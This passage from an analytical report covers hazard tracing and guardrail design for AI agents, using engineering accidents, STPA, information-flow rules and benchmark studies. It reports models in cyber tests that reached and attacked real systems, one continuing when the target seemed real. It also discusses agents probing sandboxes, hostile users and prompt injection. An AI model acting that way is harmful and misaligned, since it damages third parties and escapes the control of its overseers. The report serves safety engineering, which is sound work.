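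Of the five cases, this one most strongly supports tracing. A backward search of the router's code at any time from 2003 on would have shown that Power Peg served no current requirement. A forward search from the hazard "the router sends orders that customers did not place" would have shown that no control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

Knight reviewed its controls because a federal rule required it to. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A review that starts from existing controls can find broken ones but not missing ones. An agent developer who lists the guardrails and checks that each one runs is doing the same kind of review.

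Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices, a mistake that cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask what else could send erroneous orders. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, it addressed one cause of the hazard rather than the hazard itself.

A matrix would not have revealed the missed server. The SEC suggests a simpler remedy for that, a written procedure requiring a second person to check each installation. The forward search also works only if somebody has written the hazard down, and people who never imagined a faulty router would not have given it a row in the matrix. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

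### Boeing 737 MAX: more authority, same assessment

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The aircraft had a new software function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down without any action by the pilots. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), the failure of a single sensor triggered MCAS in both accidents and put the aircraft into dives that the pilots could not counteract. The sensor measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

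Late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. To make it effective there, Boeing increased how far one activation could move the horizontal stabilizer (the adjustable surface on the tail) from about 0.6 to about 2.5 degrees. It did not update the safety assessment it had given the FAA with the new figure. The link between the figure and the assessment was then stale, and a tracing tool would have marked it as suspect as soon as the figure changed.

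Someone would then have had to decide whether the hazard's severity rating still held. The rating mattered because relying on one sensor is harder to justify when the effects of a failure are worse. The decision depended on how quickly pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted nose-down movement, and Business Jet Traveler lists faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the committee's findings. An engineer who shared those assumptions could have concluded that pilots would cope and cleared the flag.

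### Agents that reached real systems

Accounts of AI incidents are much shorter than these reports, and they usually come from the company whose system caused the incident. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

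The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that they also ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released products, because a pre-release test is meant to measure what a model can do. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

Switching off the safeguards was reasonable, but it left isolation as the main barrier between the models and other people's computers, much as AECL relied on software to prevent overdoses. Anthropic and its partner assumed the isolation was in place. Checking before each run that the environment could not reach an outside address would have tested that assumption at little cost. Anthropic had to search for such cases afterwards, first in more than 141,000 evaluations and later in 481 million transcripts.

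A model may notice that its target is real and stop, but its judgement is not a reliable second barrier. In some runs the models tried to stop. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic adds that the models never strayed from their assigned exercises or hid what they had done, and that it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

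Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person if the model is aggressively probing its test environment or unexpectedly has internet access. A review of recent tests found further configuration mistakes that models had used, none of which led to a breach of outside systems. The review was in effect a successful search for untested controls, but it took place after the incidents.

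Some restrictions rest on the assumption that the model will treat a refusal as final. A test of such a restriction should therefore cover what the agent does after the refusal.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure, which the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. Querying a matrix can find a listed hazard that has no control, but it could not have found these failures because they were not listed.

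In August, after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI announced that it had paused AI training for two weeks. Under the new rules described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the run. The process can take up to an hour, longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital lost $460 million. A safety requirement for an agent that can act that fast should therefore state how quickly the control must work, and its test should measure that time.

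### Why the missing link looks obvious afterwards

It is easy to find the gap in a chain once an investigator has shown where the chain broke. The Mars Polar Lander is an unusual case because experts looked for the gap before the landing. After losing another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL had more than 50 senior specialists draw up a tree of everything that could go wrong during the descent. They listed a premature touchdown signal, but had no concerns after the contractor described how it had designed and tested the software. They finished their report two days before the landing, having identified the right hazard but accepted a faulty link in the chain.

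An engineer found the fault by chance during a test of the next lander. The engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later cut out too soon.

Accident reports also cover only the systems that failed. None of the seven safety-critical projects that Rempel and his co-authors audited fully conformed to its traceability guideline. If nearly every project has missing links, an investigator will find some after nearly every accident. What matters is the ratio

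P(missing link | accident) / P(missing link | no accident)

Accident reports can show only how often a traceability link is missing in systems that failed. If the link is missing almost as often in systems that did not fail, its absence is no evidence that better tracing would have prevented an accident. A fairer comparison would take one specific kind of link, such as the one between a hazard and a test of its control, and also count how often it is missing in similar systems that did not fail.

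Investigators also found many causes besides the broken link. The House committee said the Boeing crashes were "not the result of a singular failure, technical mistake or mismanaged event" (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). JPL's board blamed tight funding and found that much of the lander's development staff had worked 60 hours a week for long periods. A trace review would have added to the same people's work, and they might have rushed it too.

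On a generous reading, simple queries alone would have revealed the problem only at Knight, and only if somebody had kept the list of requirements up to date. For the Mars lander, the answer depends on how finely the engineers had divided their requirements. In the other three cases, somebody would have had to question an existing link or reconsider a judgement about the hazard. Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions, rather than the code.

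Even good tracing does not protect against wrong or incomplete requirements. The inquiry board praised the traceability of Ariane 5's documents, but the specification at the centre of the failure left out the rocket's trajectory. The 737 MAX was certified under a process that requires developers to trace software to its requirements, and on both fatal flights MCAS behaved as its requirements specified.

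## Deriving agent guardrails from hazards: demonstrations

Knight Capital's reviewers listed the controls they already had and checked that those worked. Hazard analysis instead starts with the harm and works back to the controls needed to prevent it. Several research groups have tried this on AI agents, and their prototypes show how much of the chain from loss to control a team can build before an incident.

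### How STPA works

Leveson and Thomas teach System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in their handbook. Older methods mostly identify parts that could break. STPA also identifies possible accidents in which every part does what its designers intended, as the MCAS software did on both fatal 737 MAX flights. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides the method into four stages.

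In the first stage, analysts list the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, then invert each hazard into a constraint, such as "the agent must not pay the same refund twice". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds second-level constraints, if-then statements about what the system must do once it is in the hazardous state. For instance, if the refund agent has paid twice, the shop must find out the same day.

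The second stage produces a diagram of the control structure. A controller is anything that gives commands, such as a person, a team, a program or an agent. Arrows run from each controller to whatever it controls, and other arrows show the feedback it gets. Missing arrows can show why a safeguard fails. For example, the employee who approves refunds gets no feedback about earlier refunds on the same order, so approval can't stop a duplicate refund.

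In the third stage, analysts ask four questions about every command. The table shows the answers for the email tool of an agent that reschedules meetings. Each answer is an unsafe control action, meaning a command (or a missing one) that leads to a hazard in some situation.

| Could it cause a hazard if the agent... | Example for the email tool |
|---|---|
| does not send the email? | The meeting moves to 3 p.m. and a colleague turns up at noon. |
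| sends it? | The email explains the move by mentioning a private appointment. |
| sends it at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The email goes out, then the calendar rejects the change. |
| stops too soon or goes on too long? | The agent notifies two of the five people attending. |

The fourth stage looks for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. In the second row, the calendar may return full titles when the agent needs only the times, or the model may not recognise a title as private. These causes need different controls. Analysts write the hazards beside each unsafe control action during the analysis, so nobody has to reconstruct the trace links later.

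Mylius does not claim that only STPA can find such causes. STPA breaks "what could go wrong?" into many small questions, which makes it easier than in a brainstorming session to see what nobody has considered. For the refund agent, an analyst who asks about going on too long could well find the six payments of 100 dollars that slip under the cap.

There is little evidence on whether the analysis is worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. The defects they found suggested that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If so, it would have been worth the effort, but it is much easier to judge what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

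### From a leaked appointment to two rules

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Aarya Doshi and colleagues derive guardrails from hazards for a small calendar agent. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, which conflicts with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the meeting's attendees and reveals the appointment. There is no attacker, and every tool works. The user agreed to the new time without seeing the wording of the email.

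Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA. They list the stakeholders and what each one values, invert the values into losses, and ask which agent behaviours could cause each loss. They then write requirements for the losses that matter enough, and refine each requirement into a specification that a program can check.

| Step | Leaked appointment | Late notice |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The user's privacy | Timely communication with the other attendees |
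| Loss | Private information leaks | Attendees learn of a change too late |
| Requirement | Notification emails contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | After changing an event, the agent promptly notifies all other attendees |
| Specification | Event details are private to people not attending; anything derived from them is at least as private; no email may contain data private to its recipient | One email to every attendee directly follows each change |
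| Enforcement | Block the email, or ask the user | Require the email, and allow the first one without asking |

Turning the requirement into a specification is the most important step, because it replaces "private information", a term a model would have to interpret, with a fact that a program can look up. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so its details count as private from him, whatever the appointment is called.

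This is an information-flow rule, which depends on where data came from. Let *R*(*d*) be the set of people who may see a piece of data *d*. Text composed from *d*₁ and *d*₂ may go only to people in *R*(*d*₁) ∩ *R*(*d*₂). Only the user may see the appointment, while the user and Bob may see the meeting. An email that draws on both may therefore go only to the user, so the check blocks the copy to Bob.

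This rule is awkward to apply to language models. The agent has to read the calendar to find the conflict, and the appointment then stays in the model's context, where it could influence anything the model writes. A strict check would treat every later email as derived from the appointment and block them all, including the notice that the second specification requires. Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy that has this effect, which is to block all email once the agent has listed events. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, allowing only approved templates, or asking the user when the recipient is outside the company. The developer has to choose among these options, each of which sacrifices some safety, flexibility or convenience.

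The second specification is a rule about order, so it could not have prevented the leak. The agent sent the right email at the right moment, and only the text was wrong. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that enforces the order of an agent's actions, and it states this limit explicitly. The system covers releases that go live before approval and approvals that an agent uses twice, but not a permitted call that carries a secret in its arguments. A matrix could easily hide the difference between these two kinds of failure if it had one row for "agent misuses the email tool" and a cross under an order rule.

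The first specification also seems to have a gap, because its prohibition names only the email tool. The agent could write the reason for the move into the meeting's description, and Bob would read it in his own calendar. The shortened analysis started from losses and did not go through every command. Asking the four questions about the tool that changes events would probably have revealed the gap.

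### A check on a model of the agent

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic, which comes with a program that searches the description for violations. They described the tools, the messages and the steps an agent can take, and labelled the data as private or not. They defined the hazard as private data reaching a tool that should not have it. Without the rules, the program quickly found a sequence of steps that put private data in an outgoing email. With the rules, it found no violations, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people.

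The program searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed size. A search up to ten steps cannot find a leak that takes eleven, although Alloy's users generally expect design errors to show up in small cases. A more important limitation is that the program searched a description of the agent, which assumes that every label is correct and that no tool call can get around the check. Nobody had yet built the software that would intercept the calls. Doshi and colleagues left that for future work, along with measuring how many risky interactions their process covers.

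The Alloy check shows that the hazard cannot occur in the described system, up to the given size, as long as the rules hold. Within those limits, the result is stronger than a cross in a matrix, which records only someone's opinion. The check tests the link between hazard and rule, but not whether a running guardrail enforces the rule.

Enforcement also depends on labels that most tools don't provide. Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which descriptions of a tool's behaviour are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues would require three labels stating what the tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and how far to trust its output. A company can vouch for the labels on its own tools, but somebody would have to certify the labels on tools from an open market, because a wrong label disables the rule without any visible sign.

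### A format for controls

Doshi's team derived two rules for one small agent. A company with hundreds of rules also needs to write them down in a consistent way, which is the purpose of Koch's seven-part tuple. Written out in full, his approved-vendor rule for a purchasing agent looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | The purchasing agent |
| Action | Create a purchase order |
| Resource | A vendor record |
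| Condition | The vendor is on the approved list |
| Decision | Allow or deny |
| Evidence | A signed record of the decision |
| Owner | The procurement department |

From this, an auditor knows which log to ask for and whom to call, and can see at once if two rules give different decisions for the same action. To trace the rule, she would need two more fields, the hazard and a test. The hazard might be that the company pays a fraudulent supplier, and the test might be an order to a vendor who is not on the list. Filling in both fields should take a few minutes while the rule's author is still around.

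Koch also gives criteria for deciding whether a requirement suits a guardrail. The software must be able to observe the relevant facts before the agent acts, the rule must be clear-cut, and a later review must come too late to prevent the harm. Requiring human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros meets these criteria, but requiring the agent to rank suppliers fairly does not. Koch therefore assigns fair ranking to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. An audit should count as a control in a matrix, but the matrix should also show that nothing will stop an unfair ranking when it happens. Koch offers his approach as a design method and has not tried it on a deployed agent.

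### Ready-made links

Teams can also take links from catalogues. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, lists fifteen threats to agents, numbered T1 to T15. ATLAS, a catalogue by the US research organisation MITRE, lists techniques for attacking AI systems and pairs them with mitigations. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the people and services around it, so that teams can look for threats in each.

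*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* turns these lists into a ten-phase procedure. Every threat of high or critical severity needs at least one control that prevents it and one that detects it. Analysts then look for each control in the source code, note the file and line, and check whether tests cover it. If they cannot see the code, they must treat the controls as only planned unless the vendor supplies evidence. This would catch uncovered threats and untested controls, and it is stricter about both than most of what agent developers publish. But it has no step for finding controls without a threat, so it would not flag the refund agent's banned-word list.

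*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, the framework from Singapore's government technology agency, organises its links by capability. Each risk must combine an element of the agent, a way of failing and a resulting hazard. For example, malicious websites can manipulate an agent that can search the internet, which could lead to almost any of the listed hazards. Different tools often provide the same capability, so a link to "internet access" stays valid when a team replaces one search tool with another. The paper argues that customised assessments of every agent are unsustainable, and that threat modelling is too complex for developers without security training. Both points seem fair for an organisation with many agents.

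The calendar agent shows what a team can lose by borrowing a guardrail instead of deriving one. GovTech's table of risks and controls includes the risk that an agent that sends official communications may send personal or sensitive data. The suggested control is an output filter that detects personal data. A filter that searches for names, numbers and addresses would let the words "STD treatment appointment" through, though a good model might catch them. The information-flow rule would block them because of where they came from. A trace matrix would not show this difference, because the filter and the rule would get the same cross against the hazard.

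Catalogues also miss risks specific to one business. GovTech's table covers unauthorised transactions and stolen payment credentials but has no row for paying the same refund twice, although the fraud checks it recommends might catch some duplicates. The framework suggests keeping only risks supported by academic research or an industry case. This keeps the list short, but a particular shop's retry rule is unlikely to appear in published research. A catalogue is most useful after a team has made its own list.

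### Rules compiled from policy documents

Many companies already have written policies for their agents, and several tools translate these into guardrails. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares its system with others, including ShieldAgent, which derives logical rules from policy documents. Such tools can record the sentence each rule came from, so part of the trace takes almost no work.

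Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tried this on product requirements, design documents and prompts from two internal applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre. A model extracts the rules and links them to their sources, a second model checks them, and a program turns them into instructions for a classifier. Security engineers approve, reject or edit the result. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53 per cent of the rules that security engineers had listed by hand for the human resources application and 19 per cent for the security application. None of the other three models found more than 18 per cent.

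Those models are old, and current ones would surely find more. But overlooked sentences are hard to notice, because every rule in the output has a source and the trace therefore looks complete. A reviewer could catch these omissions by reading a list of the sentences that produced no rule. The prompt in *VIGIL* (2026) makes a related failure visible by requiring the model that translates a policy to write "Unsupported" when it cannot tie a rule to the actions and terms it has been given.

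Even a perfect translation lets us trace a guardrail only as far as the policy sentence it came from. For example, one sentence in the human-resources documents allows the agent to read only resolved cases, but it doesn't give a reason. Open cases may contain accusations that nobody has investigated yet, or resolved cases may simply be more useful for writing help articles. If a manager later wants the agent to read open cases as well, the trace won't show which reason applies. A query for orphans would not find this rule, just as it would not have found the alignment function on Ariane 5, because the rule has a parent, even though the parent has no stated reason. Policy authors could fix this by adding the hazard to each sentence when they write it.

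### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA involves answering many small, repetitive questions, so researchers have given this work to language models. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses a model to generate unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and the links between them.

Early results were mediocre. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses of both ChatGPT and Gemini when the models worked alone. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested another method of hazard analysis and found that only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios were semantically valid. The models also seldom proposed safeguards other than procedures.

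In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and applied STPA to their own tool, which runs STPA with language models. The hazards included unlogged model calls and reports emailed with errors still in them. They derived eight principles for the tool's machinery from these hazards and added 21 for the analyses it writes, such as giving every safety constraint a measurable condition.

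A file in the tool's code links each of the 29 principles to the place that enforces it, and an automatic test checks that the place exists. The principle against exporting faulty reports, for example, points to the code that blocks the PDF and the email. If a programmer deletes or renames that code, the test fails. Any agent developer could easily copy this approach. The test detects missing controls but not weakened ones, so it would still pass if a programmer changed the code to let everything through.

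Tetteh and colleagues then asked whether models analysing the tool would arrive at the same principles. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 and all 8. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, recovered 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8. For a second tool, which reviews code, the stronger pair recovered 17 and 8.

"Recovered" somewhat overstates the result, because all 29 principles were in the models' instructions and a program scored the answers by searching for keywords. A high score may therefore partly reflect a model repeating what it read. However, in a single comparison with fixed settings, the weaker pair mentioned six of the eight machinery principles when its instructions contained none of them, and only three when they contained all 29.

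Tetteh and colleagues also argue that the eight principles are specific to AI tools. In one comparison, the weaker pair had all 29 principles in its instructions and mentioned none of the eight when analysing a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump or a drone's landing system. But when given only the eight, the same pair mentioned one for the brake and two for the pump. In repeated runs with all 29, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned an average of 3.7 of the eight for the pump. An earlier run suggested that models found all eight only with the fullest instructions, but the researchers report that this result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings. No safety engineers have scored the analyses, so we don't know how many of the hazards were sensible or what the models missed.

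The tool's trace links are complete because a fixed program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and question, and the model has to fill each one. In the Opus analysis, 39 commands and four questions gave 156 slots. The model filled every slot, linked each to a hazard and wrote a constraint for each. It never chose "not applicable", though a human analyst probably would have for some slots. The slots usefully stop the model from skipping a question, but it can still write something pointless or leave a controller out of the diagram in the first place.

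Using models also shifts work from writing to reviewing. On the brake, the pump and the landing system, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Reviewing the longer list would take an engineer about 30 hours at ten minutes per action. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), an automated STPA tool produced 5,138 candidate requirements for a medical-record agent. A trace matrix with thousands of rows would be hard to use, however good the rows were.

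### Estimating what an analysis missed

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that nobody can verify before deployment whether a hazard analysis is complete, because its quality is the share of all real hazards that it finds, and the total is unknown. He worries that a model's draft makes this problem worse, because engineers who start from it spend their time checking the hazards it lists and don't look for ones it missed. He estimates, without having measured it, that checking takes up 60 to 70 per cent of their effort.

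Whether an engineer looks for hazards before or after reading a model's draft could affect how many they find together. Suppose the engineer working alone finds 60 per cent of the hazards and the model independently finds 50 per cent. Together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 per cent. If reading the model's draft first reduces the engineer's own share to 30 per cent, the total falls to 65 per cent. If it reduces that share to 20 per cent, the total is 60 per cent, the same as the engineer would find without the model.

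It is unclear whether the effect is that large. The students in Dekhtyar and colleagues' tracing experiment seem to have largely replaced the draft with their own judgement. But they were choosing from a list of possible links. A hazard analyst has to think of things that are not listed, and a draft could plausibly do more harm there. In any case, Siddique's remedy takes little extra effort. People can do their own analysis first and then ask the model what they missed, or they can work separately from the model and then compare results.

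When analysts work separately, the overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards are still missing. If one analyst finds *n*₁ hazards, another finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, a formula biologists use to estimate fish populations. For example, if the analysts find 12 and 10 hazards, with 6 on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The lists contain 16 different hazards, so about four are missing. The estimate is probably too low, because hazards that are hard for one analyst to find tend to be hard for the other. It is still better than no estimate, and none of these demonstrations reports one.

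### Keeping derived links up to date

Upkeep has received even less attention than completeness. Mylius expects the control-structure diagram to make updates easier because it shows which commands a change affects. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a program that teams can rerun when a policy document changes, and *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes rule files that a program can compare between versions. Kholkar and Ahuja leave automatic regeneration for future work. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* calls for a review after every major change or incident and at least once a quarter. None of the projects followed its links through a year of changes to a working agent, so nobody knows how many links would have become outdated or how many hours repairs would have taken.

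The wording of a rule may matter as much as the schedule for reviewing it. Suppose the calendar agent gets a fourth tool, which posts messages in the company's chat. The specification about private data names only the email tool, so the agent could announce the medical appointment to the whole office without breaking the rule. If the rule covered every tool labeled "writes to people outside the event", it would apply to the chat tool without being rewritten, provided someone gave the tool that label. If they forgot, the crosses in the matrix would stay the same and would not reveal the gap.

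## Testing whether agent guardrails work

Finding a gap that a matrix doesn't show requires running the agent and comparing what it does with a written requirement. Most published safety tests for agents have no such requirement.

### Benchmarks without a stated rule

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Yining Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 80 benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring method) for the security and safety of tool-using agents. They found that 49 give the agent no security or safety requirement. Another 19 give only vague goals, such as telling the agent to refuse "anything unsafe" without explaining what counts as unsafe. Seven state rules that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions. The researchers could not classify the remaining five.

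A benchmark can be informative even if it doesn't state the rule it tests. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, and most people would agree that it should. But unstated rules can conflict. In one task of CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for sales and customer-service agents, the agent must refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified, while in another it must answer almost the same question. No single requirement fits both tasks, so a developer couldn't say what a guardrail that passed them was enforcing.

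Of the seven benchmarks with checkable rules, five have rules for the agent as a whole, and all five cover agents with one job, such as changing airline bookings. Rules are easier to list when an agent has few tools. Even so, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for these narrow agents have no rules for the agent as a whole. Benchmarks reflect what interests researchers, and companies may well have better rules that they don't publish.

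### How many rules a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues then asked how many requirements a symbolic guardrail could enforce. They studied τ²-Bench's airline agent, CAR-bench's in-car voice assistant, and MedAgentBench's assistant for electronic medical records. The last had no safety policy, so they generated one. They excluded sentences that were not requirements on the agent's behaviour, which left 126 requirements.

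| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed logic |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 51 | 42 |
| CAR-bench (car) | 18 | 17 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 |

For 88 of the 93, a simple check is enough, such as validating a tool call's arguments, asking the user for confirmation through ordinary code, or sending a prewritten reply. The airline agent, for instance, must not cancel a flight the customer has already taken. One lookup inside the cancellation tool would enforce this, but the benchmark relies on a sentence in the prompt instead. The other five, all medical, need rules about the order of actions or the origin of data, like those for the calendar agent.

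Fixed logic probably can't enforce 33 of the requirements, which concern tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. Under one of them, the airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder version that a program could enforce by blocking compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want my money back" would then get no compensation. Rewriting a requirement to suit a guardrail can change what the requirement protects, so someone should check the new wording against the original hazard.

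### Five thousand candidate requirements

The medical policy came from two sources. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated STPA tool, using GPT-5, then produced 5,138 more candidate requirements. The researchers randomly sampled 205 of these (4 per cent) and used a program to sort them into ten groups. A model merged entries within each group, leaving 77 entries. The researchers randomly chose 20 of those, split them into 43 single rules and removed five duplicates, leaving 38 rules.

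Sampling is reasonable for estimating what share of requirements a program can enforce, which was the purpose of the study. It is a poor way to build a hazard list. If *k* of the 5,138 candidates describe the same hazard, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is about

1 − 0.96ᵏ

The chance of appearing in the sample is 87 per cent for a hazard with 50 candidates and 4 per cent for a hazard with one. Choosing 20 of the 77 merged requirements reduces the 4 per cent to about 1 per cent. The sample therefore mostly keeps hazards that appear many times in the tool's output, which an engineer would probably have thought of anyway. To find the rare ones, a developer would do better to merge duplicates across all 5,138 candidates first and then read the results in order of severity.

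The guardrails in the final experiment covered even less. Of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, the benchmark already enforced one, and the researchers built guardrails for 23. The other ten required medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Some of those ten could matter more to a patient than many of the 23.

### Runs with and without guardrails

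Hong and colleagues ran each agent with and without the symbolic guardrails. The prompt contained the full policy in both conditions. They counted violations in the runs without guardrails by setting the checks to record forbidden calls instead of blocking them. They tested two versions of the medical agent without guardrails, one with eight specific tools and one with two generic tools for sending web requests.

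| Agent | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Task success without and with guardrails | *p*-value for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% | 1.00 |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical, GPT-5, specific tools | 23% | 59% → 67% | below 0.01 |
| Medical, GPT-5, generic tools | 39% | 64% → 67% | 0.27 |
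| Medical, specific tools, hostile users | 62% | not measured | |
| Medical, generic tools, hostile users | 78% | not measured | |

Writing a rule in the prompt was clearly not enough to make these models follow it. The stronger model broke fewer rules, and current models would presumably break fewer still. But simulated hostile users raised the violation rate from 23 to 62 per cent with the same tools. A model played these users and tried to talk the agent into breaking a particular rule.

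The rates may be somewhat too high. Some guardrails need information missing from the original tool call, such as the customer's ID. In those cases the researchers rewound the run and asked the model to make the same call with that information included. If the model could not supply it, they counted the run as unsafe, even though the action might have been harmless.

Task success did not fall in any comparison, although three of the gains in the table could easily be chance. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, too few to show a small effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues offer a plausible reason why blocking can help. A blocked call returns an error message naming the rule it broke, so the agent can try a permitted action instead of finishing with a wrong one. A guardrail that returned only "denied", without naming the rule, might not help the agent at all.

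### The rule that blocks also keeps the score

The reported violation rate with guardrails is zero in every row. This number adds no information, because the same rule decides what to block and what counts as a violation. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the zero rate holds "by construction" and measured violations only in the runs without guardrails. A wrongly written rule would also produce a rate of zero. If a programmer typed the refund agent's cap as 5,000 dollars instead of 500, the agent could pay 600 dollars without being blocked, and the test would still report no violations.

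The study's own example of a guardrail shows how this could happen with a less obvious mistake. The guarded version of the airline's cancellation tool takes a customer ID as well as a ticket number, and checks that the ID matches the ticket's owner. But the agent supplies the ID, so if a stranger asks to cancel someone else's ticket, the agent could look up the owner's ID and enter it, and the check would pass. A second rule that requires the ID to match the logged-in user would prevent this, but a score based only on the first rule could not show that the second was missing.

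CAR-bench provides a partly independent check because its own scorer, which partly relies on a language model, assesses whether each run followed the whole policy. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the guardrails, which is good evidence that they helped. The remaining 0.03 may come from the one rule they could not enforce or from scorer errors.

A better test of a guardrail is whether outcomes get worse without it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Trace-to-Architecture*, on an agent that carries out simulated science experiments. Their action checks block, among other things, premature "focus" commands, which commit the agent to an object as its answer. When they removed the checks, the number of tasks with a focus command that the checks would have blocked rose from 0 to 30 out of 241. The zero is again true by construction, but the simulator scores the tasks separately,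 and 16 tasks that had not failed fatally now did. In 12 of these, the fatal step was the focus command that the check would have blocked, so the check had been blocking harmful commands.

For the refund agent, the equivalent test would compare the bank account with the orders after each run, ignoring the guardrails' logs. A second person should write the test and base it on the hazard, without reading the guardrail's code. It would reveal a mistyped cap, a duplicate refund, or six payments of $100 for a single order.

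Engineers can also check a test by breaking the control on purpose, a technique called mutation testing. If the shop raises the cap to 5,000 dollars, test V1, which requests 501 dollars, should fail. If the shop breaks the cap only for refunds in euros, V1 will still pass, which shows that the shop needs another test.

Rules can also be too strict. In a household simulation, Wang and colleagues added a check that stopped the agent from picking up any object of the wrong type. One task required the agent to examine an object under a lamp, and the check stopped it from picking up the lamp. Overly strict rules are easier to find than lax ones because they make the agent fail tasks it should be able to do, while a lax rule may cause no visible failure until somebody exploits it.

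### What fifty clean trials prove

A symbolic guardrail always gives the same answer to the same input, so an engineer can learn a lot from a few tests at the boundaries. If a neural guardrail makes no errors in a test, that result only limits how high its error rate is likely to be.

Suppose the shop sends the refund agent's injection classifier 50 malicious emails, chosen independently from the kind it expects to receive, and the classifier catches all of them. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. To find the highest miss rate that the test has not ruled out at 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

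(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A classifier that misses almost 6 per cent of attacks would still pass this test one time in twenty. If the shop received 1,000 such emails in a year, about 58 could get past the classifier. As a rule of thumb, the miss rate could still be up to about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 299 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes nearly 3,000.

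The trials also have to be independent. If the 50 emails are really ten attacks, each worded in five ways, the classifier may treat all five versions alike. In the worst case, the shop has only ten independent trials, and the miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) had this problem in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, which used 25,000 prompts to test a gateway against prompt injection. They grouped the near-copies, which left 21,807 groups, and repeated their comparisons with each group as a unit. One result was no longer statistically significant.

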